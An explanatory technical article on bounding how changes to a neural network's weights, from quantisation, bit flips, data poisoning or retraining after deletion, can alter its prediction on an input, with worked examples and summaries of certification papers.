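# Bounding how changes in a neural network's weights can change its prediction on a test input

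## What does it mean to guarantee a prediction when the weights may change?

A neural network that sorts inputs into classes is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets from examples. The weights usually stay fixed after training, so the same input always gets the same answer. But training can produce different weights if someone tampers with a few examples, or if a company retrains without the data of a person who asked for it to be deleted. Weights can also change after training, when an engineer rounds them to fit on a small chip or radiation flips a bit in the memory that holds them. In any of these cases, one may want a proof that the network would still give the same answer on a particular input, such as one patient's scan. Bounding methods supply such proofs by starting from a set that contains every version of the weights that could occur and deriving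 limits on the network's output for that input.

### The network and its margin

Much of the theory concerns feed-forward ReLU networks. Such a network passes a vector through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a second vector called the bias, and replaces every negative entry of the result with zero. The replacement step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU: ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). Writing z₀ = x for the input, layer k computes

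zₖ = ReLU(Wₖ zₖ₋₁ + bₖ).

The matrix entries and biases are the parameters, or weights for short, and θ is the list of all of them. The final layer has no ReLU. Its outputs are the logits, one raw score per class, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The margin is the predicted class's logit minus the highest other logit.

A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs, two hidden values, two classes and no biases. Its first-layer matrix has rows (1, −1) and (0.5, 1), its second-layer matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −0.5), and the input is x = (2, 1). The hidden values are

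h₁ = ReLU(1·2 − 1·1) = 1 and h₂ = ReLU(0.5·2 + 1·1) = 2.

The logits are 1·1 + 1·2 = 3 for class 1 and 1·1 − 0.5·2 = 0 for class 2, so the network predicts class 1 with a margin of 3.

### The smallest margin over a set of weights

The nominal network is the one with the weights actually obtained, before anyone considers a change. Let c be the class it predicts on x. For any other weights θ, let m(θ) be the logit of class c minus the highest other logit, so that m(θ) turns negative once another class overtakes c. Let Θ, the parameter set, contain every weight vector that could occur. The problem is then to find

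the minimum of m(θ) over all θ in Θ.

If the minimum is positive, class c scores highest for every weight vector in Θ, so the prediction cannot change. In *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) posed the problem in this form for the case where each weight may move by at most ε, and sought the largest ε that keeps the minimum positive. They and Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, measure the margin from the input's true class, which is the same as class c whenever the nominal network classifies the input correctly.

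A positive lower bound on the minimum is enough to guarantee the prediction, so we don't need to find the minimum exactly. Most methods in this field compute such a bound efficiently.

None of this is necessary when someone knows the new weights. A company that has already retrained can load the new network, feed it x and read off the answer. If a dozen versions are possible, it can run all twelve. Bounds matter when the change is unknown or the versions are too many to try. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, count the versions for an attacker who corrupts computer memory. Suppose that a network stores K parameters with Q bits each, and that the attacker alters m parameters by flipping between one and n bits in each. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the number of possible networks is

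C(K, m) × (C(Q, 1) + … + C(Q, n))ᵐ.

Flipping a single bit in a network with a million 8-bit parameters can produce 8 million networks. Flipping one bit in each of two parameters can produce about 32 trillion. Changes to the training data are even harder to check exhaustively, because a real-valued example can be altered in infinitely many ways and each alteration would need its own training run. Testing a random sample of the resulting networks can find one that fails, but it can't prove that the untested ones don't.

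### Kinds of parameter set

The shape of Θ depends on what one knows about the change, and simple shapes are easier to work with.

A weight box gives each weight its own lower and upper limit, independent of the others. Rounding weights to the nearest multiple of q produces a box because each weight moves by at most q/2. Analog chips, which store weights as physical quantities, also produce one because small variations between devices shift every weight a little. Bit flips match a box less closely because they move a weight to one of a few separate values. For example, a weight stored in four bits as −1 becomes 7, −5, −3 or −2 when one bit flips. Zhang and colleagues cover all of these values with a single interval, here from −5 to 7.

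A norm ball limits the overall size of the change. Evans and Tanner combine the changes in all the weights into one vector and measure its length, for instance as the square root of the sum of squares. They focus mainly on compression, which includes rounding, pruning (setting some weights to zero) and low-rank projection (replacing a matrix with a simpler one close to it). *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) bounds how far norm-bounded changes can reduce the margin between a pair of classes.

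A polytope is a set defined by linear inequalities, Aθ ≤ d, which can require weights to move together. In the small network, if the two second-layer weights on h₁ always rise or fall by the same amount, at most 0.1, both logits shift equally and the margin stays at 3. A box with the same limits can't include this constraint, so it also contains the case where one weight falls to 0.9 while the other rises to 1.1, which gives logits of 2.9 and 0.1 and a margin of 2.8.

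An analysis of training can produce both boxes and polytopes. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) encloses all the weights that training could reach when someone alters up to n examples within stated limits, removes up to n, or replaces up to n with arbitrary new ones. Altering or replacing examples represents data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a training set, while removing them represents a deletion request. Replacement also matters for differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any one person in its data. The paper also considers a more precise kind of set, with quadratic and whole-number constraints, that takes much more computation.

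When training is random, the weights it could produce need to be described by a probability distribution. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) studies networks whose training ends in such a distribution instead of a single weight vector. A normal distribution can produce arbitrarily large weights, so a minimum over every weight vector it could produce is of little use. The guarantee is instead that a network drawn from the distribution behaves acceptably with at least a certain probability.

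### What a certificate asserts

A method is sound if it never certifies something false. It is complete if it certifies everything that is true, given enough time. Fast methods usually give up completeness, so when one fails to certify a prediction, the prediction may be fragile or the method's bounds may be too loose.

This happens with a common test, which Sosnin and colleagues use. They compute a lower and an upper limit for every logit over the whole of Θ, and certify the prediction if the lower limit for the predicted class exceeds the upper limits for all the others. The test is sound, and it covers infinitely many networks with a few comparisons. If the first weight in the first row of the small network ranges from 0.5 to 2.5 and the rest stay fixed, h₁ ranges from 0 to 4. The first logit, h₁ + 2, then ranges from 2 to 6, and the second, h₁ − 1, ranges from −1 to 3. These ranges overlap,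 so the test fails. Yet the margin is (h₁ + 2) − (h₁ − 1) = 3 for every one of these networks. The first logit reaches its low of 2 when h₁ = 0 and the second reaches its high of 3 when h₁ = 4, so no single network does both. Bounding the difference between the logits directly would avoid this failure.

Exact methods can recover completeness, but they are slower. Zhang and colleagues first run a fast interval-based analysis, then pass the parameters it could not prove safe to an exact optimisation solver. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) takes a similar approach to poisoned data. It classes Abstract Gradient Training as sound but incomplete, and instead encodes the training run as one exact optimisation problem, with the starting point and the order of the data fixed.

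Completeness also depends on Θ. The interval from −5 to 7 that covers the flipped bits contains the value 4, which no single flip can produce. If the prediction changes at 4 but not at any value a flip can produce, even a perfect solver working over that interval will fail to certify the prediction.

A prediction is certified stable if a sound method has shown that it is the same for every weight vector in Θ, and certified correct if it also matches the true label. A prediction that is certified stable can still be wrong, in which case the network makes the same mistake throughout Θ. Stability may be enough for deletion requests, where the question is whether removing somebody's data would have changed the prediction.

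Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs whose predictions are both correct and certified as stable. Suppose that a network classifies 95 of 100 test inputs correctly and that a method certifies 80 predictions as stable, of which 78 are correct. The certified accuracy is 78%, and every network in Θ classifies at least those 78 inputs correctly. The lowest accuracy of any network in Θ may well be higher than 78%. Some of the other 17 correct predictions may be stable even though the method cannot prove it, and those that are not may fail under different weights, so that no single network in Θ gets them all wrong.

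### Why changed weights are harder than changed inputs

A larger literature covers the reverse case, where the weights stay fixed and the input changes, typically because an attacker slightly alters an image. The certificates are much the same. For example, *TorchLean* (2026), which formalises neural networks in the proof checker Lean, bounds the logits over a region of inputs and compares them. Determining exactly whether the prediction can change is NP-complete, so many tools instead compute bounds that take less computation, as *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) explains. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) adapts one of those tools to bound the network's loss on a fixed test input, treating the weights as intervals.

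The adaptation changes the arithmetic. With fixed weights, each layer computes Wz + b, which is linear in the unknown z, and only the ReLUs bend the function. Take the ReLUs away and the whole network collapses into a single linear map. With unknown weights the first layer is still linear, because the input is a known vector. From the second layer on, unknown weights multiply activations that are themselves uncertain. In the small network, write w for first-layer weights and v for second-layer weights, each with its row and column. As long as both hidden values stay positive, the margin is

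m = (v₁₁ − v₂₁)(2w₁₁ + w₁₂) + (v₁₂ − v₂₂)(2w₂₁ + w₂₂).

This expression is bilinear, meaning it is linear in the v's when the w's are fixed and vice versa, but not linear in both at once. Each additional layer adds another set of unknowns to the products.

A convenient test for any bounding method is to let each of the eight weights move by up to 0.1 in either direction. In the nominal network, the term v₁₂h₂ is 1 × 2 = 2. Raising w₂₁ from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts h₂ to 2.2, and so the term to 2.2. Raising only v₁₂, to 1.1, also gives 2.2. Raising both gives 1.1 × 2.2 = 2.42, which is 0.02 more than the two separate effects add up to. This excess is small here, but in a deep network such products run through every layer. Weng and colleagues identify this coupling between layers as the complication that arises when weights change but not when inputs change.

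Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, measures the added difficulty by its computational complexity. For a network without ReLUs, the usual questions about changed inputs are linear programs, which can be solved in polynomial time. If the weights can vary inside a box, deciding whether some choice of weights produces a specified output is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. For ReLU networks, Wurm proves the corresponding result for the certifier's question, whether every weight vector in the box keeps an output above zero. The hardness holds even when the input is fixed at a single value, and it persists for very narrow boxes, so tightening the hardware's tolerance does not make exact checking easy in general. Solvers that treat changed inputs as mixed-integer linear programs cannot simply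 add the weights as variables, because the constraints would no longer be linear.

Wurm's proof for boxes requires one stored number to feed two connections, as happens in convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights at many positions in an image. The complexity over a box is still an open problem for networks in which every connection has its own independent weight, and many of the methods operate in this setting. Bit flips are a milder case because a corrupted parameter takes one of finitely many values, and Zhang and colleagues prove that checking for them is NP-complete. If the change stays inside one layer, the products of unknowns disappear because the inputs to that layer keep their nominal values.

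## How much can a prediction change when only one layer is altered?

### The last layer

When only the last layer changes, each logit is a linear function of the altered weights, and the coefficients are the entries of the nominal hidden vector z. The smallest possible margin then has an exact formula.

Let v_c and v_j be the rows of the last matrix that produce the logits of the predicted class c and of a rival class j. If the rows change by d_c and d_j, the gap between the two logits changes by

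(d_c − d_j)·z.

Suppose that each weight can move by up to e. The gap falls fastest when every weight in row c moves so as to lower its logit and every weight in row j moves so as to raise its own. Each entry zᵢ then costs the gap 2e|zᵢ|, and the total loss is 2e‖z‖₁, where the 1-norm ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The loss is the same for every rival, so the runner-up catches up first. The prediction is stable if

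e < margin / (2‖z‖₁).

In the small network, z = (1, 2) and the margin is 3, so the threshold is 3/6 = 0.5. At that threshold, the two rows can become (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 0), which makes both logits equal 1.5. If the biases can also move by e, the margin can shrink by another 2e, as though z had one more entry equal to 1.

A limit on the overall size of the change leads to a different norm. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Let D be the matrix of weight changes, with Frobenius norm at most r. To find the change in the gap, multiply each entry of D by the matching entry of a matrix that has z in row c, −z in row j and zeros elsewhere, then add up the products. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at least −r times the Frobenius norm of that second matrix, which is √2‖z‖₂. Here ‖z‖₂ is the ordinary length of z. The inequality becomes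 an equality when D points in exactly the opposite direction, so the bound is exact and the condition for stability is

r < margin / (√2‖z‖₂).

For the small network this is 3/√10, or about 0.95. The worst change subtracts (0.3, 0.6) from the first row and adds it to the second, which again ties the logits at 1.5.

### Turning an altered layer into an altered input

If we alter only one inner layer, its input a keeps its nominal value. Its pre-activations, the numbers it computes before applying ReLU, are u = Wa + b.

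If each weight can move by up to e, each pre-activation can move by up to e‖a‖₁ in either direction. Each pre-activation has its own row of weights, so they can move independently, and the reachable values of u form exactly a box. If the weight change instead has Frobenius norm at most r, the shift in u has length at most r‖a‖₂. Any shift s within that length is possible, because the weight change s aᵀ/‖a‖₂² produces it and has Frobenius norm ‖s‖₂/‖a‖₂, which is at most r. The reachable values of u therefore form exactly a ball.

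The layers after the altered one have known weights, so the question is whether a fixed network keeps its prediction while its input u varies over a box or a ball. This is the standard problem of verification against changed inputs, and existing tools for it apply unmodified. An exact tool gives an exact answer, except when the altered layer is convolutional. A convolutional layer's shared weights prevent its pre-activations from all varying independently, so a box around them gives a sound certificate but includes combinations that no choice of weights can produce.

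For the first layer of the small network, a is the input (2, 1), with a 1-norm of 3. The pre-activations range over 1 ± 3e and 2 ± 3e. Both last-layer weights on h₁ equal 1, so h₁ cancels and the margin is 1.5h₂. The smallest possible margin is 1.5(2 − 3e), which is positive for e below 2/3. If the Frobenius norm of the change is bounded instead, the threshold is 2/√5, or about 0.89. Past these thresholds h₂ can reach zero, which ties the classes. No choice of first-layer weights puts class 2 ahead, because h₂ cannot be negative.

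### Certified radii for single layers

Weng and colleagues published an early certificate of this kind in 2020, using linear bounds for the layers after the altered one. If a later pre-activation can lie anywhere between a negative value l and a positive value u, ReLU bends within that range, so they enclose it between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l), one through the origin and the other through (l, 0) and (u, u). They then work backwards from each logit, choosing the upper or lower line at each neuron according to the sign of its coefficient. This gives two linear functions of the altered weights, one that never exceeds the logit and one that never falls below it. As in the last layer, the minimum and maximum of a linear function over a box have a closed form. A bisection search then finds the largest ε for which the lower bound on the true class's logit stays above the upper bounds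 on the others. The ReLU bounds come from work on altered inputs, including CROWN, which also passes linear bounds backwards through the network.

Bounding each logit separately and comparing the bounds gives the exact threshold for the last layer, where each logit has its own weights. In earlier layers, the logits share weights, and this method can greatly underestimate the threshold. When the first layer of the small network varies by e, the first logit can fall to 3 − 6e and the second can rise to 4.5e. These limits meet at e = 2/7, or about 0.29, although the true threshold is 0.67. The ReLU bounds don't cause this gap, since both pre-activations stay positive up to e = 1/3. Bounding the margin directly gives the true threshold of 0.67.

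Weng and colleagues tested the method on ten-layer image classifiers, altering one of the last four layers at a time. They compared the certified radius with the largest weight change made by an attack that forces chosen images into wrong classes while trying to keep other images' classes unchanged. The results for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, were as follows.

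| Altered layer | MNIST, certified | MNIST, attack | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 0.000004 | 0.036 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 0.00005 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 0.0007 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 0.027 | 0.15 |

At layer 10, the attack's changes are roughly six to nine times the certified radius. Loose bounds cannot explain that gap, because no ReLU follows the last layer. The attack must also do more than change one prediction. At layer 7, its changes are about 9,000 times the certified radius for CIFAR-10 and 21,000 times for MNIST. Weng and colleagues attribute the smaller radius at earlier layers to linear bounds that loosen as they pass through more layers, but they also take it as a sign that earlier layers are more vulnerable. The attack figures only modestly support the claim about vulnerability. Between layers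 10 and 7 of the MNIST network, the attack's changes shrink by less than half while the certified radius shrinks about 4,000-fold, so most of the drop in the radius probably comes from the bounding method.

They also used the radii to guide quantisation, which stores weights at low precision. Their procedure chooses the rounded weights by minimising the training loss while limiting how far each layer's weights may move from their original values. They set the limit using the certified radii of 100 training images, usually at the median. For an eight-layer network trained on photographs of house numbers, adding this limit to the procedure raised test accuracy by around 10%. Looser limits gave lower accuracy. In a six-layer network stored with six bits per weight, accuracy was 83% when the limit equalled the largest radius among the 100 images, and fell to 76.1% when the limit was ten times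 larger.

However, the rounded network has no certificate for individual inputs, because half the images have a radius below the median and each radius assumes that only one layer changes, whereas quantisation changes them all. A method presented at SPLASH (2025), a programming conference, adds a correction mechanism that guarantees the quantised network gives the same classification as the original, while using 3.8 times less computation on average.

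### The smallest change that produces a chosen output

Evans and Tanner instead choose a new output and look for the smallest change to one layer that would produce it.

Suppose that the layers after the altered one are locally invertible, so that exactly one nearby vector of pre-activations, u*, leads to the chosen logits. The weight change D then has to satisfy Da = u* − u. The smallest solution is the one used above to fill the ball, and its Frobenius norm is

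‖u* − u‖₂ / ‖a‖₂.

Their Theorem 3.1 extends this to several inputs at once, for example when one prediction has to change while others keep their outputs. Put the layer's input vectors into the columns of a matrix A and the required shifts into the columns of a matrix S. The smallest change is

D* = S A⁺,

where A⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix. For a single vector a it equals aᵀ/‖a‖₂². The proof is short. If the required shifts are achievable, every solution of DA = S has the form SA⁺ + Q, where QA = 0. The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared norms add, and the smallest solution has Q = 0. If no single change can achieve all the shifts, SA⁺ gives the best fit in the least-squares sense. The required change can be very large when two inputs reach the layer as nearly identical vectors but need different shifts.

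The size of the change needed depends on the target output. In the small network, reaching the tie (1.5, 1.5) through the last layer takes a change of norm 0.95, the same as the exact threshold. Reaching it through the first layer means moving the pre-activations from (1, 2) to (1.5, 0), which takes a change of norm about 0.92, but reaching the tie (1, 1) through that layer takes only 0.89. Finding a safe radius requires minimising over every output that changes the prediction, so the result for one chosen output is not a certificate.

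The invertibility assumption also matters, and it fails, for example, when no pre-activations produce the chosen output. If someone wants logits of (1, 2) in the small network and treats ReLU as though it left every number unchanged, the formula gives pre-activations of (5/3, −2/3). The real ReLU turns −2/3 into zero, so both logits are 5/3. Evans and Tanner note that ReLU causes no such problem when the current and target pre-activations are all positive, provided the rest of the later layers can be inverted.

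Many pre-activations can also lead to the same output. ReLU sends every negative number to zero, and a layer with more neurons than there are classes can usually produce the same logits from many different activations. Applying the formula to one of these pre-activations gives a change that works, but a smaller one may exist. Evans and Tanner therefore describe the result in such cases as an upper bound on the smallest change. A change of that size is enough to alter the output, but a certificate requires a lower bound, a size below which no change can alter the prediction.

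They checked the theorem on a five-layer network that sorts points in the plane into four classes. Its activation function, leaky ReLU, can be inverted because it shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. For one point, they chose an output that lowered the top logit and raised the runner-up by equal amounts, just enough to swap them. The formula gave minimum changes of 0.421, 0.198, 0.151, 0.104 and 0.105 for layers one to five. They then trained one layer at a time to change the prediction, with a penalty on the size of the change. Seven of the fifteen runs succeeded, all with changes larger than the formula's minimum. The closest were 0.110 in layer four and 0.112 in layer five. The eight failed runs stayed below the minimum. These results agree with the theorem, but they don't rule out a smaller change that alters the prediction by reaching a different output.

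### Guarantees for low-rank compression

Low-rank compression starts from the singular value decomposition, which writes the last-layer matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where the σ's are positive and decreasing, the u's are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the v's. Compression to rank k keeps the first k pieces. Let δ be the vector with 1 for the true class, −1 for the runner-up and zeros elsewhere. Evans and Tanner show that the gap between the two classes falls by exactly

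s_k = the sum over i > k of σᵢ(δ·uᵢ)(vᵢ·z).

If s_k exceeds the margin, the prediction changes. The gap stays the same if z is perpendicular to every discarded v, or if δ is perpendicular to every discarded u. With more than two classes, guaranteeing the prediction requires repeating the calculation for every rival, since compression may lift a class other than the runner-up above the predicted class.

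The small network's last matrix has singular values of 1.5 and 1. Compressing it to rank 1 gives rows (1.2, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.3), and logits of 2.4 and 1.2. The margin falls by 1.8, but the prediction does not change. The norm threshold cannot guarantee this, because the discarded piece has Frobenius norm 1, which exceeds the threshold of 0.95. The exact formula can, because it uses the direction of the change as well as its size.

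Evans and Tanner applied the formula to a ResNet18, a standard image classifier, whose last layer has rank 10. They had trained the network so that compression would change its predictions on certain inputs. One ordinary image had a margin of 19.24. Compressing the layer to ranks 9 through 6 reduced this margin by between 4.34 and 6.00, so the true class stayed ahead of the runner-up. An image from the affected group had a margin of 8.21, which fell by at least 15.06 at each rank, so its prediction changed. The drop was 17.51 at rank 7 but 15.06 at rank 6. Discarding more of the matrix can therefore reduce the margin less, so each rank has to be checked separately.

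When compression affects many layers, the single-layer formulas no longer apply. For pruning, Evans and Tanner used a Lipschitz bound, which limits how much the output can change per unit of change in the weights. On one image, the bound guaranteed that the prediction would stay the same when they removed 10% of the weights, but not when they removed 11%. The prediction changed at 17%. They estimated the Lipschitz constant numerically at the original weights, so the guarantee holds only if the true constant is no larger than the estimate.

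For the language model Phi-2, the researchers replaced the inverse in Theorem 3.1 with a linear approximation. The resulting calculation suggested that the model could be compressed from rank 2,560 to about 1,900 without changing its outputs on the samples they examined. They call this calculation sensitivity analysis, not a formal certificate.

### One faulty weight or flipped bit

The simplest change to a layer is a single faulty weight. In the last layer, changing one weight by t changes its logit by t times the entry of z that the weight multiplies. The small network's prediction stays the same if any one of these weights changes by less than 3/2 = 1.5, which is three times the threshold for changing all the weights together. In an inner layer, a faulty weight changes one pre-activation linearly and doesn't affect the others in that layer.

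Flipping one bit can move a weight to only a few points along that line. Computers usually store quantised weights as whole numbers in two's complement, where the leading bit carries the sign. In a Q-bit number, flipping the lowest bit changes the stored value by 1, the next by 2, and so on up to 2^(Q−1) for the sign bit. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the largest weight or bias in a layer corresponds to 2^(Q−1) − 1. Flipping a sign bit therefore moves a weight by slightly more than the size of the layer's largest parameter.

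Suppose the small network stores each weight in three bits, as a multiple of 0.5 between −2 and 1.5. Its eight weights allow 24 single-bit flips. Two of these change the prediction, each leaving a margin of −1. One turns the last-layer weight v₁₂ from 1 to −1, and the other turns v₂₂ from −0.5 to 1.5. Two flips in the first layer each bring h₂ to zero and tie the classes. All four flip a sign bit, and the other 20 flips leave class 1 ahead.

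Tests with random flips can miss such cases. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, in which each bit had a 0.03% chance of flipping. Most trials did little damage, but 26 raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, above 100, and the worst raised it to 6,442. Flipping a single bit could reproduce some of these failures. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) derives the expected squared error that random flips cause. This helps in comparing designs, but the average can be low even if a few flips are disastrous.

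Zhang and colleagues built BFAVerifier to cover every flip. It checks one parameter at a time, allowing up to a set number of flipped bits. It encloses the parameter's possible values in two intervals, one for each sign, because an interval that spans zero gives looser bounds. It then bounds the network's outputs with linear functions, extending the earlier DeepPoly method to allow for an unknown weight. If the bounds are too loose, it splits the interval in half and tries again. If it still can't verify a parameter, it uses an exact solver with a yes-or-no variable for each value a flip could produce, so that it checks only those values.

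For a single input and a single flip, one could run every altered network. The tool is more useful when the input can also vary, because each altered network would otherwise need its own verification. In tests on parameters sampled from 8-bit MNIST networks, checking the flips one by one took about 488 hours of GPU time. The interval analysis took about 15 hours and proved slightly more parameters safe.

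A prediction can be certified stable only if every parameter is safe, so it can fail even when almost all of them are. Zhang and colleagues checked 20 fixed images on each of six small 8-bit networks, allowing one flipped bit. In every network, interval analysis proved an average of at least 99.2% of the parameters safe. Yet only 51 of the 120 predictions were certified stable, and the solver found a flip that changed each of the other 69. They also tested 4-bit and 8-bit versions of two larger networks with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, allowing up to four flipped bits in one parameter. There they proved the prediction stable in 239 of 240 checks on fixed images.

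Results were worse for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, where the inputs also varied over a region. BFAVerifier settled 147 of 165 cases within an hour each, proving safety in only 14 and finding counterexamples in the other 133. The vulnerable parameters were mostly in the early layers of the ACAS Xu networks but in the middle layers of the small MNIST networks, so there is no general rule about which layer to protect. The tool can instead list the parameters it failed to prove safe, and an engineer can protect only those.

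These experiments cover only quantised networks. In the usual 32-bit floating-point format, flipping one exponent bit can turn 0.078125 into 1.25 × 2¹²⁴, and Zhang and colleagues argue that networks in this format are almost always breakable. The experiments also alter only one parameter at a time. Zhang and colleagues leave open how to group pairs of parameters efficiently, and the reduction to an altered input no longer applies when the two parameters are in different layers.

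## How do norm and Lipschitz bounds cover changes in every layer?

The exact single-layer formulas require knowing the layer's input, but when every layer changes, only the first layer's input is known. Norm bounds avoid this requirement by tracking only the size of the error as it moves through the network. They are quick to compute at any depth, but they ignore the error's direction, so they can greatly overestimate how much the prediction can change.

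### One term for each altered layer

Suppose a network has L layers and the matrix of layer k changes from Wₖ to Wₖ + Dₖ. Swapping in the altered layers one at a time, starting from the input, gives a chain of networks from the original to the fully altered one. The total change in the logits is the sum of the changes at each swap.

Layers 1 to k − 1 are already altered before swap k, and the swap leaves them unchanged, so layer k receives the same input z′ₖ₋₁ before and after it. The swap therefore changes layer k's pre-activations by Dₖz′ₖ₋₁. The later layers still have their nominal weights, so the remaining step is to bound how much they can magnify this difference.

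The spectral norm of a matrix, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. It equals the largest singular value. ReLU never moves two vectors further apart, so the later layers magnify a difference by at most the product of their spectral norms. Writing f and f′ for the logits before and after the whole change, this gives

‖f′ − f‖ ≤ the sum over k of (‖W_L‖ ⋯ ‖Wₖ₊₁‖) × ‖Dₖ‖ × ‖z′ₖ₋₁‖.

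Each term is the product of the later layers' gain, the size of the weight change and the length of the incoming activations. If a bias also changes, the sum includes the length of that change times the same gain. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) similarly describes how, in any network split into two parts, the output's sensitivity to weights in the first part depends on the second part's sensitivity to its input.

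The altered activations z′ₖ₋₁ are unknown, but in a network without biases their norm is at most ‖x‖ times the product of (‖Wᵢ‖ + ‖Dᵢ‖) over the layers before k.

In the small network, both matrices have spectral norm 1.5 and the input (2, 1) has length √5. If every weight can move by up to 0.1, each change matrix has spectral norm at most 0.2. The first layer contributes at most 1.5 × 0.2 × √5, or about 0.67. The altered hidden vector has length at most 1.7 × √5, or about 3.80, so the second layer contributes at most 0.2 × 3.80, or about 0.76. The logit vector can therefore move by at most 1.43. The margin between two logits shrinks fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount, which multiplies the limit by √2. The margin starts at 3 and can fall by at most 2.02, so the prediction is certified stable.

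Running the nominal network tightens this bound with almost no extra computation. The hidden vector is (1, 2), with length √5, and the first layer's changes can lengthen it by at most 0.2 × √5. Its length after the changes is therefore at most 2.68 instead of 3.80, which lowers the bound on the margin loss to 1.71.

### A lemma from generalisation theory

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, condensed this argument into a single formula. Their Lemma 2 covers ReLU networks without biases, and requires that the change in each layer be no larger than 1/L of that layer's own spectral norm. Under that condition,

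‖f′ − f‖ ≤ 2.718 × ‖x‖ × (‖W₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖) × (‖D₁‖/‖W₁‖ + … + ‖D_L‖/‖W_L‖),

where 2.718 is the base of natural logarithms.

The proof works through the layers in order. At each layer, the existing error grows by a factor of at most ‖Wₖ‖ + ‖Dₖ‖, and the layer's own change adds a new error. The condition on Dₖ keeps the growth factor below (1 + 1/L)‖Wₖ‖. Over L layers, the product of the extra factors of 1 + 1/L is less than e (about 2.718), however deep the network is.

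The small network easily meets the condition, since the changes have norm 0.2 and the limit is 0.75. But the lemma allows the logits to move by 3.65 and the margin to fall by 5.16, so it cannot certify the prediction. The bound is this loose because of the lemma's constant, which nearly triples the bound on the logits from 1.34 to 3.65. In the direct calculation, the interaction between the two layers raised the 1.34 only to 1.43, an increase of about 7%.

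That hardly matters for the lemma's original purpose in generalisation theory, the study of how well a network's performance on its training examples predicts its performance on new ones. In the PAC-Bayes approach, the guarantee is stronger when more random noise can be added to the weights without much effect on the output. Neyshabur and colleagues used the lemma to find a noise level at which, with probability at least one half, no logit moves by more than a quarter of a chosen margin on any input of limited length. They then derived a bound on the error rate that grows with the product of the spectral norms and shrinks as the margin or the number of training examples increases. They were interested in how this bound scales and left its constant factors unspecified. But a certificate for one prediction has to compare the numerical bound on the output change with that prediction's margin,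 so a factor of 2.718 can determine whether the prediction is certified.

*PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023) applies the same kind of bound directly to the gap between two classes' scores. It also allows the input to move by up to ε, which replaces ‖x‖ with ‖x‖ + ε in every term.

### Bounding the margin directly

Spectral norms work well when the limit is on the overall size of the weight change. If each weight has its own limit (a weight box), sums of absolute values often work better. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) uses these sums to bound the gap between any two classes' scores.

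Start with one altered layer, N, whose weights can each move by e. Each of its pre-activations can then move by at most e‖z_N₋₁‖₁. If no entry of a vector moves by more than t, no entry of the next layer's output moves by more than t times R(W), the largest sum of absolute values in any row of that layer's matrix. At the last layer, the gap between classes c and j depends on the difference between their rows, v_c − v_j. The gap can therefore change by at most

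e × ‖z_N₋₁‖₁ × R(W_N₊₁) ⋯ R(W_L₋₁) × ‖v_c − v_j‖₁.

If the last layer itself changes, the limit is 2e‖z_L₋₁‖₁, the same as the exact formula.

When several layers change, Tsai and colleagues add up these terms, but replace the nominal activations entering each layer with the largest values they can reach after the weights change. For the small network with e = 0.1, the first layer contributes 0.1 × 3 × 1.5 = 0.45. The hidden values can rise to 1.3 and 2.3, so the last layer contributes 2 × 0.1 × 3.6 = 0.72. The total is 1.17, close to the true worst loss of 1.05.

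The extra 0.12 comes from treating the layers separately. h₂ falls to 1.7 in the first-layer term but rises to 2.3 in the last-layer term, which cannot both happen in one network. For a general e, the bound is 10.5e + 12e², whereas the true loss is 10.5e until the classes tie. The two nearly agree for small changes, but the bound can certify the prediction only up to e = 0.227, although the prediction is stable up to e = 0.286.

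Tsai and colleagues compute the largest altered activations by raising every weight after the first layer and moving each first-layer weight in the direction that raises its neuron's activation. This gives the maximum when there is one hidden layer, but with more layers, negative weights can make the result too small. Suppose that the input is 1, two first-layer neurons each have weight 1, and a second-layer neuron computes 2h₁ − h₂. If every weight can move by 0.1, their method gives 2.1 × 1.1 − 0.9 × 1.1 = 1.32. Lowering h₂ to 0.9 instead gives 2.1 × 1.1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.5. If the two classes have equal last-layer weights on this neuron, the all-layer theorem limits the change in their gap to 0.264, but the gap can change by 0.3. Replacing the computed values with proven upper limits on the altered activations makes the bound valid.

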